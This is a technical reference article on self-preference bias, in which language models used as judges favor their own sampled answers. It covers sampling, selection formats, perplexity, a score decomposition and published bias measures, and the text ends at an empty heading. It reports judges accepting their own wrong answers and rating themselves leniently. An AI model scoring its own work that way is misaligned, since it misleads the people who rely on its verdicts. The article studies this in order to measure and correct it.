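# Self-preference bias when language models rank their own sampled outputs

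## How a language model chooses among its own answers

Self-preference bias is a language model's tendency to rate its own answers above those of other models or people by more than their quality warrants. Developers use models as judges to rank chatbots, to produce feedback for training, and to pick the best of several answers to one question. In the last case, the judge is often the same model that wrote all the answers.

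*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered a grade-school word problem several times. In the problem, Elise writes the full alphabet twice, writes half of it once, then rewrites everything she has written so far, and the model has to find the total number of letters. In one answer, the model added 52 and 13 to get 65, then doubled that to get 130. In another, it also got 65 for the rewriting but added it only to 52, leaving out the half alphabet, and got 117. The experimenters then put the answers into one prompt and asked the same model to select the most consistent one. The model grouped two answers that agreed on 130 and selected the first of them, which is correct.

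Each answer in such a set is called a candidate. The generator is the model that wrote the candidate, and the judge is the model that scores candidates or picks one. In within-model selection, the same model is both generator and judge, and all the candidates are its own.

For Elise's letters, a short program could have replaced the judge by picking the most common number, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. Counting doesn't work for summaries or essays, because no two candidates match. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) therefore has the model itself choose. The model writes eight candidates, then reads them all in one prompt and names the most consistent. The Elise prompt is adapted from that paper. It asks for the most consistent answer rather than the best one, on the reasoning that a model can more easily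 check whether answers agree than whether they are right. Other methods do ask for the best answer, which requires the judge to have some knowledge of what is correct.

### Why one model gives different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If $Q(x)$ is the model's probability for token $x$, the temperature-adjusted probability, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) writes it, is

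$$Q^{t}(x) = \frac{Q(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_i Q(x_i)^{1/t}}$$

If three possible next tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and at 0 the sampler always takes the most probable token.

Each token joins the context for the next, so one early difference can affect the rest of the answer. The two Elise candidates match up to the 65 and differ in the final sum. Answers can differ even at temperature 0, because on ordinary servers the load causes small numerical differences. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed his birth in "Queens,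 New York" and 8 in "New York City".

Researchers raise the temperature to get more varied candidates. Chen and colleagues used 0.6 for one model and 1.0 for another. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled candidates at 0.7, then had the same model choose among them at 0 to keep randomness out of the choice.

Correctness varies more between samples for some questions than for others. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on tasks that a program can grade, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If the model's temperature-0 answer is right, the chance of a right answer starts at 1 and only falls as the temperature rises. If that answer is wrong, the chance starts at 0, rises to a single peak and then falls, so the model needs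 some randomness to produce a correct candidate.

Several draws help further. If one sample is right with probability $P$, then $K$ independent samples are all wrong with probability $(1-P)^K$. With $P = 0.2$ and five samples that is about 0.33, which leaves a two-in-three chance that at least one candidate is right. Somebody still has to find it. Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *GenSelect*, give figures for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 256 competition mathematics problems with 64 samples each:

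| Way of picking from the 64 samples | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| An average single sample | 60.0% |
| The most common answer | 68.4% |
| A perfect judge | 85.2% |

The 17-point gap between the vote and the perfect judge comes from problems where at least one of the 64 samples is correct but the vote picks a wrong answer. To gain those points, a judge has to choose an answer that only a minority of its own samples gave.

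Samples can differ in wording and correctness at the same time. In another example from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct calculates the price of 16 glasses when each costs $5 but every second glass costs 60% of that. One candidate breaks the formatting instruction by using seven numbered steps, but reaches the correct answer of $64. The other follows the instruction, but takes each glass to cost 60% of the one before and reaches $12.50. A judge that favors tidy formatting would be more likely to choose the wrong answer.

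One model's samples also share habits, and a habit common to all the candidates gives a judge no reason to pick one over another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports phrases that recur word for word across a model's responses to open-ended questions, and across the responses of different models too. The overall similarity of such responses is disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs expressing different ideas pass the earlier paper's similarity threshold, so much of the measured similarity may come simply from answering the same prompt. That objection applies to the similarity scores, not to the recurring phrases.

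### Three ways to ask for a verdict

The simplest format is to score each answer separately. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked for a rating from 1 to 10. Toshniwal and colleagues had the judge check a solution's arithmetic, logic and completeness and end with "Yes" or "No". This takes only one call per candidate, but Zheng and colleagues point out that separate scores may miss subtle differences. Candidates from one model are often similar, and if four out of five get an 8, the scores provide no way to choose among those four.

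The judge can compare two answers directly and either pick one or declare a tie. Comparing every pair among 64 candidates takes 2,016 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes only 63, in six rounds, but one bad judgment can eliminate the best candidate early.

The judge can also choose from a numbered list of candidates by returning the number of the best one. Toshniwal and colleagues showed the judge 16 candidates at a time, so 64 candidates needed five comparisons over two rounds. Much longer lists did not fit into the context window of QwQ-32B, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. To save room, they gave the judge summaries of the solutions instead of the full reasoning, and early trials showed a modest benefit when a different model wrote the summaries. So even when a model chooses among its own answers, it may be reading another model's wording.

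This kind of selection is in use, and researchers now train models to do it. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains small reasoning models to pick an answer from a list rather than merge the candidates into a new one, partly because earlier work found that merged answers often just copy one of the candidates.

### Reading a preference from "A" and "B"

A printed verdict of "A" hides how close the call was. The probabilities behind it do not, and many studies of self-preference work with those. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, take the judge's probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B" at the point where the verdict is due, and scale them so that the two add up to 1:

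$$\text{score}_A = \frac{p(A)}{p(A) + p(B)}$$

Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.54 to "A", 0.36 to "B" and 0.10 to other tokens. The first answer's score is its share of the probability on the two labels, 0.54/0.90 = 0.60. Suppose that when the answers are swapped, so that the same text is labeled B, the judge assigns 0.60 to "A" and 0.30 to "B". The text now scores 0.30/0.90 = 0.33. Its average over both orders is 0.47, so it narrowly loses even though it won in the first order.

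Swapping the order of the answers is meant to counter position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer for its place in the prompt. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), for instance, the judge preferred the first text 58.1% of the time. One remedy is to average the results from both orders. Zheng and colleagues use a stricter one, counting a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. Swapping does not reduce length bias, a judge's tendency to favor the longer answer even when it is no better, because the same answer is longer in both orders.

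Ratings can also be computed from the judge's probabilities. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked the judge for a rating from 1 to 5 and averaged the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. Probabilities of 0.1 for "3", 0.6 for "4" and 0.3 for "5" give an average of 4.2. These averages can distinguish between candidates that would otherwise all have received a 4.

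If a judge gives its own texts an average score of 0.6, it may have a mild preference for them in every case or a strong preference in a few, so the average does not necessarily mean that it picked them 60% of the time. The difference matters for selection because a mild preference changes the choice only when the candidates are otherwise nearly tied.

The score also depends on whether the judge writes an explanation before choosing. Wataoka and colleagues let it write one and then read the probabilities, while *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* reads the first token after the question. If the explanation favors one answer, the letter that follows is presumably almost certain, so a score near 1 may reflect the argument the model happened to sample.

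### Preference, recognition and familiarity

Panickssery and colleagues distinguish self-preference from self-recognition, which are easy to confuse. They define self-preference as a model favoring its own outputs over texts by other models and by people, and self-recognition as a model's ability to tell its own outputs from such texts. They use "self" in a purely empirical sense to mean that the judge and the author are the same model, without claiming anything about whether the model has a notion of itself.

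Self-preference and self-recognition can occur separately. A model that writes in bullet points and rates bullet points highly will favor its own answers, even if it can identify them no better than chance. Another model might reliably identify its own text and still grade it as an impartial judge would. Finding both in one model therefore does not show that self-recognition causes self-preference.

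A strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right rather than biased. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this objection to tests that compare a judge's text with another model's. The stricter definition of self-preference therefore counts only preference that answer quality does not explain. For example, *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, measures how much more a judge prefers a related model's answers than human raters do. It then subtracts the corresponding excess for six control judges, in case models in general prefer that style more than people do.

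One candidate for what drives the favor is familiarity, and the usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave each token in view of the ones before it. For judging answers, the question counts as part of what came before. Take a four-token answer whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. Replace the last token with one that had a probability of 0.0001 and the perplexity rises to about 18. The model is then as surprised, on average, as if it had picked each token blindly from 18 equally likely ones.

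Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same sentence can have low perplexity for one judge and high perplexity for another. A model's own samples tend to have low perplexity for it, almost by construction, because it drew them from its own probabilities. Wataoka and colleagues confirmed this by measurement. They proposed that judges overrate low-perplexity text whoever wrote it, which would make self-preference a side effect of that bias. Perplexity doesn't measure truth, so a wrong sum in habitual phrasing can have a lower perplexity than a right one in unusual phrasing.

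### An effect that the first data could not settle

Zheng and colleagues were the first to name the suspected tendency of model judges to favor their own answers, calling it "self-enhancement bias," a term from social psychology. They had six models answer 80 two-part questions and compared each model's win rate under model judges with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Because they had little data and the differences were small, Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the bias exists. They also noted that a controlled test is difficult because it requires rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and rewriting usually changes the quality.

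Later studies have better controls, but almost all of them still make that comparison between the judge's answer and someone else's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), for example, defines the bias as favoring one's own outputs over other models' outputs. The concern has since spread to selection within a single model. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) lists "potential judge-model bias" among the drawbacks of letting a model judge its own samples. It is less clear what that bias would act on, because the 130 and the 117 came from the same model and a bonus for authorship would go to both. Since nearly all the evidence on self-preference comes from comparing a model's answers with someone else's, it is unclear what that evidence implies when every answer is the model's own.

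## What can and cannot bias a choice when every candidate has the same author

Authorship is not the only thing that can distort a judge's score. To separate the biases that can change a choice from those that can't, write the score that a judge gives to a candidate $y$ as a sum:

$$s(y) = q(y) + b \cdot \text{own}(y) + \lambda f(y) + e(y) + \text{noise}$$

This decomposition is this reference's own analysis, meant as an aid to reasoning and not as a model fitted to data. Its terms are:

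- $q(y)$ is the true quality of the answer, the score a perfect judge would give it.
- $\text{own}(y)$ is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if another author did, so $b$ is the authorship effect, the number of points that authorship alone adds.
- $f(y)$ is the familiarity of the wording, which is high when the text has low perplexity for the judge. $\lambda$ is the number of points the judge gives per unit of familiarity.
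- $e(y)$ is the effect of an error that the judge shares with the generator. In the problem about 16 glasses, a model that takes each glass to cost 60% of the one before may misread the price in the same way when it judges, and so give a wrong total full marks.
- The noise is whatever changes from run to run, such as the explanation the judge happens to write before its verdict.

The closest published version is in *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which models a judge's score as the response's true quality plus the judge's bias toward it. The probability that the judge prefers one response to another is the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+\exp(-x))$ of the difference between their scores, so a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The paper compares a judge's answer with another model's and assumes that the judge has no bias toward the other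 model's answer, so the judge's bias toward its own answer remains in the difference. It doesn't cover the case where the judge wrote both answers. In that case authorship is the same for both, but familiarity and shared error can still differ, and the paper combines all three in a single bias term.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) treats the authorship effect as a constant. Its regression predicts a judge's rating from human ratings of the same answer, plus a fixed number of points if the judge wrote it. In the paper's illustration, a judge gives an answer of quality 0.5 a rating of 0.65 if it wrote the answer and 0.40 if another model did, so the bonus is 0.25.

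### A constant bonus cancels

Take two candidates $y_1$ and $y_2$ that the judge wrote itself. Both scores contain $b$, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

$$s(y_1) - s(y_2) = [q(y_1) - q(y_2)] + \lambda[f(y_1) - f(y_2)] + [e(y_1) - e(y_2)] + \text{noise}$$

The same argument holds with more candidates, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order. Neither the size nor the sign of $b$ matters. (Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimated a negative $b$ for Llama 3 8B.) Familiarity and shared error stay in the equation because they differ from sample to sample.

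Suppose a judge wrote two answers, A and B, and another author wrote a third, O. The authorship effect is 2 points, and there is no shared error or noise.

| Answer | Quality | Familiarity | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (own) | 8 | 1 | 10 | 10.5 |
| B (own) | 7 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| O (outside) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With λ = 0, familiarity adds nothing to the score, so the only bias is the bonus. A then beats O by 10 to 9 although O is the better answer, which is self-preference in the usual sense. Without O, the bonus does no harm, because A beats B by one point with or without it. Under the logistic function, the bonus raises the chance that the judge prefers A to O from 27% to 73%, while the chance that it prefers A to B is 73% either way.

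With λ = 0.5, the judge picks B over A, by 11 to 10.5. B would still lead by half a point without the bonus. The choice flips from A to B once λ exceeds one third, because B's three extra units of familiarity then outweigh its one-point deficit in quality. A shared error can also flip the choice. With λ back at 0, a mistake in B that earns it 1.5 undeserved points would raise its score to 10.5, ahead of A's 10.

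Anything else the candidates share also cancels out, including a judge's general leniency, any favor it shows to models from the same company, and its general preference for model-written text. That last preference can be large. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between a human and a model description of the same item. Each model picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Żatuchin then split each result into how much the writer's text appealed to all judges, how much the judge generally favored model text, and an extra term for cases where writer and judge were the same model. The extra term was too small to detect. Within-model selection holds all three constant because every candidate has the same writer and the same judge. But if some samples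 have more of whatever makes model text attractive, that difference can still affect the choice.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) relies on this cancellation when it compares ways of supplying a model with documents to answer from. GPT-5.1 wrote all the answers and also judged them, and the paper argues that self-preference therefore "does not favor either candidate". This is correct for a constant authorship effect, but familiarity and shared error could still favor one candidate. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 80 of the same answers for how well the documents supported them. The average ratings were close, at 0.879 from GPT-5.1 and 0.860 from Claude. But if the judges had differed only by a constant bonus, they would have ranked the answers in the same order, and the rank correlation between their ratings was only 0.42. This shows that most of their disagreement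 lies in the part that doesn't cancel, though not which judge was wrong or whether the cause was familiarity, shared error or noise.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) drew both answers in each test pair from one model, partly to reduce self-preference, but warned that such pairs may be unusually hard for that model to judge. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), however, lists a remaining bias among its limitations: GPT-5-chat, which compared its own answers to different prompts, may favor an answer because of its format. A person who reviewed 20 of the trials agreed that the preferred answers were better, but found the model somewhat more forgiving of wordiness than a human engineer might be.

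### When the bonus differs between candidates

The bonus $b$ cancels only if it is the same for every candidate in a set, but it can differ from one question to the next. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that for most models the bonus was larger in open-ended question answering than in summarization, and that it depended on which aspect of an answer the judge was rating. Neither difference prevents the cancellation, because the candidates in a set all answer one question and the judge applies the same criteria to each.

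A judge's bonus for its own answers might be larger when they are wrong. Suppose a judge gives a right answer 8 points if another model wrote it and 9 if the judge wrote it, but gives a wrong answer 5 and 7 in the same two cases. The right answer leads by 3 points when other models wrote both answers, but by only 2 when the judge wrote both. Noise or familiarity can overturn the smaller lead more easily. If the bonus for wrong answers were 5 points instead of 2, the wrong answer would win by 10 points to 9.

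Testing this requires all four of those numbers, but most of the relevant studies report only the two for wrong answers. For example, *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on checking answers to medical questions about images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. A constant bonus or shared errors would produce the same result, so it can't establish that the bonus grows when the answer is wrong. The authorship effect may also be smaller than the raw figures suggest. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of a judge's apparent favor for its own wrong answers remains when another model's wrong answers replace them.

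The distinction between an authorship effect and a shared error depends partly on how we define the terms. Suppose a judge gives each of its own wrong answers one point on top of the usual bonus. We could count that point as part of $e(y)$ instead, and the ranking would be the same. Only the part of the bonus that right and wrong answers share cancels.

The bonus might also depend on how much a text looks like the judge's own. The formula sets $\text{own}(y)$ to either 0 or 1, but a judge that reads unlabeled text has only the text to go on. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduces self-preference, although it recovers when they remove the stylistic differences more completely. The synonyms don't change who wrote the text, so the bonus must depend at least partly on some feature of the text. If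 answer A is untypical of the model, with $\text{own}(y)$ = 0.4, and answer B is typical, with $\text{own}(y)$ = 1, then with $b$ = 2 and λ = 0, A would get 8 + 0.8 = 8.8 and B would get 7 + 2 = 9, so the worse answer would win. This would be hard to distinguish from a preference for familiar wording, since the samples that look most typical of a model tend to have low perplexity for it.

An answer's position in the conversation may also matter. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) cites work in which models judged an action more leniently because of its position in the conversation, while stating who had taken the action made no difference by itself. A method that shows the judge its first draft as its own earlier reply, and the alternatives as text from the user, could therefore bias the judge toward the draft.

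Even a constant bonus can hide the difference between two answers when the rating scale has an upper limit. If the scale ends at 10 and a 3-point bonus would raise A to 11 and B to 10, both get 10, and the scores no longer show that the judge considers A better. This is a realistic concern because average scores in the data of Spiliopoulou and colleagues mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale that ends at 1. Comparing the two answers directly avoids the ceiling.

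### Ranking and accepting are different decisions

A judge may have to decide whether an answer is good enough, not just which answer is best. It then compares each score with a fixed threshold, so the $b$ in the score doesn't cancel. Suppose the pass mark is 9 and a model has written three answers of quality 5, 6 and 7, so none should pass. A bonus of 2 points raises their scores to 7, 8 and 9. The ranking is still right, but the third answer wrongly passes.

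Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, has separate measures for these two abilities. Discrimination, written $d'$, is how far apart a judge's scores for right and wrong answers lie, and the criterion is where the judge draws the line between them. Imagine that wrong answers get scores around 5 and right answers around 7, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the pass mark is 6. A constant bonus of 1 point has these effects:

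| | No bonus | Bonus of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 16% | 50% |
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 98% |
| Right answer ranked above a wrong one | 92% | 92% |

The false acceptance rate triples, but the ranking is as good as before. A high false acceptance rate for a model's own answers therefore doesn't prove that the model will choose badly among them.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri observed a shift of this kind in practice, though authorship was not the cause. They had three models look for errors in mathematical solutions, in some cases after an earlier exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, the earlier repair made the models less likely to flag a correct solution as wrong, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across five wordings of the instruction. The criterion moved in all 15 combinations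 of model and wording, and in none of them could they establish a change in discrimination. (Their test for discrimination was only half as sensitive, so a small change could have escaped it.)

Authorship can also affect pass/fail verdicts. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family, after a correction for each judge's strictness and for which model had written the response. Even slight leniency lets too many answers through a fixed pass mark. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check constructed science answers against lists of ten required points. The judge's totals had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones but were 0.46 points too high on average, because it credited 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked only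 0.1% of those present.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose subtracting the estimated bias from a judge's ratings. This would help when candidates must reach a pass mark, provided the estimate holds for the task. It would not change how a judge ranks its own candidates, because it lowers all their scores equally.

Some methods combine choosing an answer with deciding whether it is good enough, by sampling answers one at a time and stopping at the first that the judge accepts. A constant authorship bonus can then change which answer is returned, even though one model wrote them all. Suppose the answers arrive with qualities 7, 8 and 9, and the pass mark is 9. An unbiased judge accepts the third. A judge that adds a 2-point bonus scores the first at 9 and accepts it, so the program never samples the best answer.

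The difference also affects how to measure bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank its own author gives it. If the outside judges rank it third on average and its author ranks it first, the bias is 2 ranks. This works when the answers come from different models. When one model wrote all four answers in a pool, every judge assigns the ranks 1 to 4, which average 2.5, so the measure averages zero whatever the judge's biases are. To detect a preference for familiar wording, researchers would have to check which of the four answers the judge ranked higher than the outside judges did.

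### How judging accuracy affects the final answer

Biases that survive the cancellation matter for selection through one number, the pair accuracy $a$, which is the probability that the judge picks the right answer from a pair of one right and one wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and draws two independent samples. With probability $p^2$ both are right, and the judge can't go wrong. With probability $2p(1-p)$ exactly one is right, and the judge finds it with probability $a$. Otherwise both are wrong and no judge can help. The probability of a correct final answer is therefore

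$$P = p^2 + 2p(1-p)a = p + p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

The second form compares the result with a single sample, which is right with probability $p$. Selection helps if $a$ is above 0.5 and hurts if it is below. For $p$ = 0.6:

| Pair accuracy $a$ | Probability of a correct final answer |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.576 |
| 0.50 | 0.600 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 |
| 1.00 | 0.840 |

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same expression as a lower bound on the improvement in each round of a knockout tournament. Applying it repeatedly with $a$ = 0.7 gives 0.696 for two samples, 0.781 for four and 0.849 for eight. With $a$ = 0.45, the probability falls to 0.552 for four samples and 0.527 for eight, so drawing more samples makes the result worse. These figures assume that $a$ stays the same in every round, which is probably optimistic because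 the wrong answers that survive the early rounds are the ones the judge tends to favor.

A constant authorship effect doesn't change the pair accuracy $a$, but familiarity and shared error do. Suppose that A in the earlier example is right and B is wrong, and that every mixed pair has the same gaps as A and B. Under the logistic rule, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowers $a$ from 0.73 to 0.38. For $p$ = 0.6, the probability of a correct final answer then drops from 0.711 to 0.541, which is below the 0.6 from picking at random. Random noise only pulls $a$ toward 0.5, so a value below 0.5 means that something systematically favors wrong answers.

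Published judging scores don't always give $a$ directly. For example, Tan and colleagues count a verdict as wrong if it changes when the two answers swap places, so a judge that guesses at random each time would score about 25% on their benchmark, not 50%.

Chen, Pan and colleagues also define both probabilities for a single question, and averaging them over a benchmark can mislead. If $p$ and $a$ are both 0.9 on an easy question and both 0.3 on a hard one, each averages 0.6, and the formula predicts that accuracy will improve from 0.600 to 0.648. Calculated separately, accuracy rises to 0.972 on the easy question and falls to 0.216 on the hard one, for an average of 0.594. Choosing slightly lowers accuracy even though $a$ averages more than 0.5, because the hard question produces more than twice as many mixed pairs and the judge usually gets those wrong.

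## How much models favor their own answers once quality is controlled

Estimates of self-preference range from below zero to a twentyfold effect. Much of this spread comes from differences in the baseline used to assess a judge's verdict on its own answer. The crudest studies have no baseline, while the most careful ones use the same judge's verdict on an equally bad answer from another model.

### Raw preference and agreement with people

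The simplest measure is how strongly a judge prefers its own answer:

$$\text{SP} = \mathbb{E}_x[s_J(x, o_J, o_R)]$$

Here $s_J$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for its own answer $o_J$ over another model's answer $o_R$ to question $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over questions. This number reflects both the judge's bias and the quality of its answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall. Qwen 3.8 27B may still favor itself even though it ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of the competing answers, because the other judges placed its answers even lower.

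Wataoka and colleagues bring in human verdicts. They borrow a definition from research on fair classifiers, called equal opportunity, and ask whether a judge recognizes the better answer equally often when it wrote that answer and when another model did:

$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

"Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge" tested eight models on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. In one conversation, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it can't see physical objects. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own reply. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (0.945), but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred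 the other answer (0.425). The difference of 0.520 was the largest of the eight. Three older open models had negative values, meaning they agreed with people more often when people preferred the other answer.

The same counts also support a much milder reading. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs (89.9%) and people picked it in 1,960 (87.6%), a gap of only 2.3 percentage points. The bias score is much larger than this gap because one model won most of the time. A second group of people who also picked GPT-4's answer 87.6% of the time, but independently of the first group, would score 0.876 − 0.124 = 0.752. That is higher than GPT-4's score, although these people have no stake in either answer. Real people would agree with each other more than that, so the example overstates the effect. Still, when one model nearly always wins, ordinary disagreement about its few losses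 looks like bias.

### Distance from a gold verdict

Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, use the simpler gap between two win rates. They call it the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and a gold judge. With $\delta$ for the quality gap between the two answers, $b$ for the judge's bias toward its own answer and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, it is

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)]$$

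One measure of self-preference takes the share of questions on which a judge model picks its own answer and subtracts the share on which gold judges pick that answer. The gold judges are three other models that decide by their combined vote. The subtraction corrects some cases where a model only appears to favor itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, but the gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself.

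The score depends on how close the answers are in quality. A bias of 0.4 raises the judge's preference for its own answer by 9.9 percentage points when the two answers are equally good, but by only 1.5 percentage points when its own is ahead by 3. The gold verdicts are imperfect. In a check on 100 questions, the stronger of two models had a win rate of 66% under the gold verdicts and 63% under human verdicts, but the gold and human verdicts agreed on only 74 of the individual pairs.

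A bigger problem is that an incompetent judge can get a high score without being biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7 percentage points against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the 14B version had only 2.1. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend larger judges. But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones picks its own half the time. If its answers should win 8% of comparisons, guessing alone produces a score of 42 points.

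Two of their experiments suggest that part of the effect comes from how models write. When another model rewrote both answers in an "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations, the models scored 2.1 and 1.1 points against each other, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers trained.

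### A regression with judge and family effects

The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues separates a judge's liking for its own answers from its general leniency and from its ability to recognize quality. With $\tilde S$ for the rating by judge $j$ and $S$ for the average human rating, the full equation is

$$\tilde S = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j \cdot \text{own} + \lambda_F \cdot \text{family} + \eta_d + \epsilon$$

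The term $\delta_j$ (unrelated to the quality gap above) is the judge's leniency toward all answers, and $\beta_j$ is how closely its ratings follow the human ones. The term $\gamma_j$ is the bonus it gives its own answers, and $\lambda_F$ is the bonus it gives other models in its family, such as an older Claude model when Claude is judging. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for the criterion (such as helpfulness or conciseness), and random error. A judge that rates at random shows no bonus for its own answers, because it treats them the same as everyone else's.

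Nine models produced a total of 5,364 answers, and three people rated each answer on each criterion. With quality controlled using these ratings, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers higher, by around 0.02 on a scale that ends at 1, while Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no such preference. That effect is small, but it is about the size of the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could change which of them ranks higher. Controlling for answer length as well barely changed the estimates, and the overall pattern remained when ratings from models of another family replaced the human ratings.

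The human ratings are the weak point. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most ratings were high, and agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If the judge's scores reflect a real difference in quality that the raters missed, the regression can count it as self-preference. The regression also averages over good and bad answers, so it can't show whether a judge overrates its own bad answers in particular.

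### Harmful self-preference

Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, look only at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other one is right. Harmful self-preference is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer in these cases. They use tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems, short programs that must pass tests, and multiple-choice questions.

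To see why this case needs its own measure, take the gap between how often a judge picks itself and how often it should. Roytburg and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = (1 - \text{Acc}) \cdot H - \text{Acc} \cdot (1 - L)$$

$\text{Acc}$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. $H$ is the probability that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and $L$ is the probability that it picks its own answer when that answer is better. With $\text{Acc}$ = 0.7, $H$ = 0.5 and $L$ = 0.9, the first part is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the second is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the bias is 0.08. If $L$ were 0.79, the two parts would nearly cancel, and the judge would appear unbiased even though it picks its own answer in half of the comparisons where that answer is worse.

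Wei-Lin Chen's group found that judges often favor their own answers even when those answers are wrong. But this harmful self-preference is measured only on questions the judge got wrong. A judge that couldn't solve a question may also be unable to tell which solution is right, and guessing would give it a harmful self-preference of 50%.

### Replacing the judge's error with someone else's

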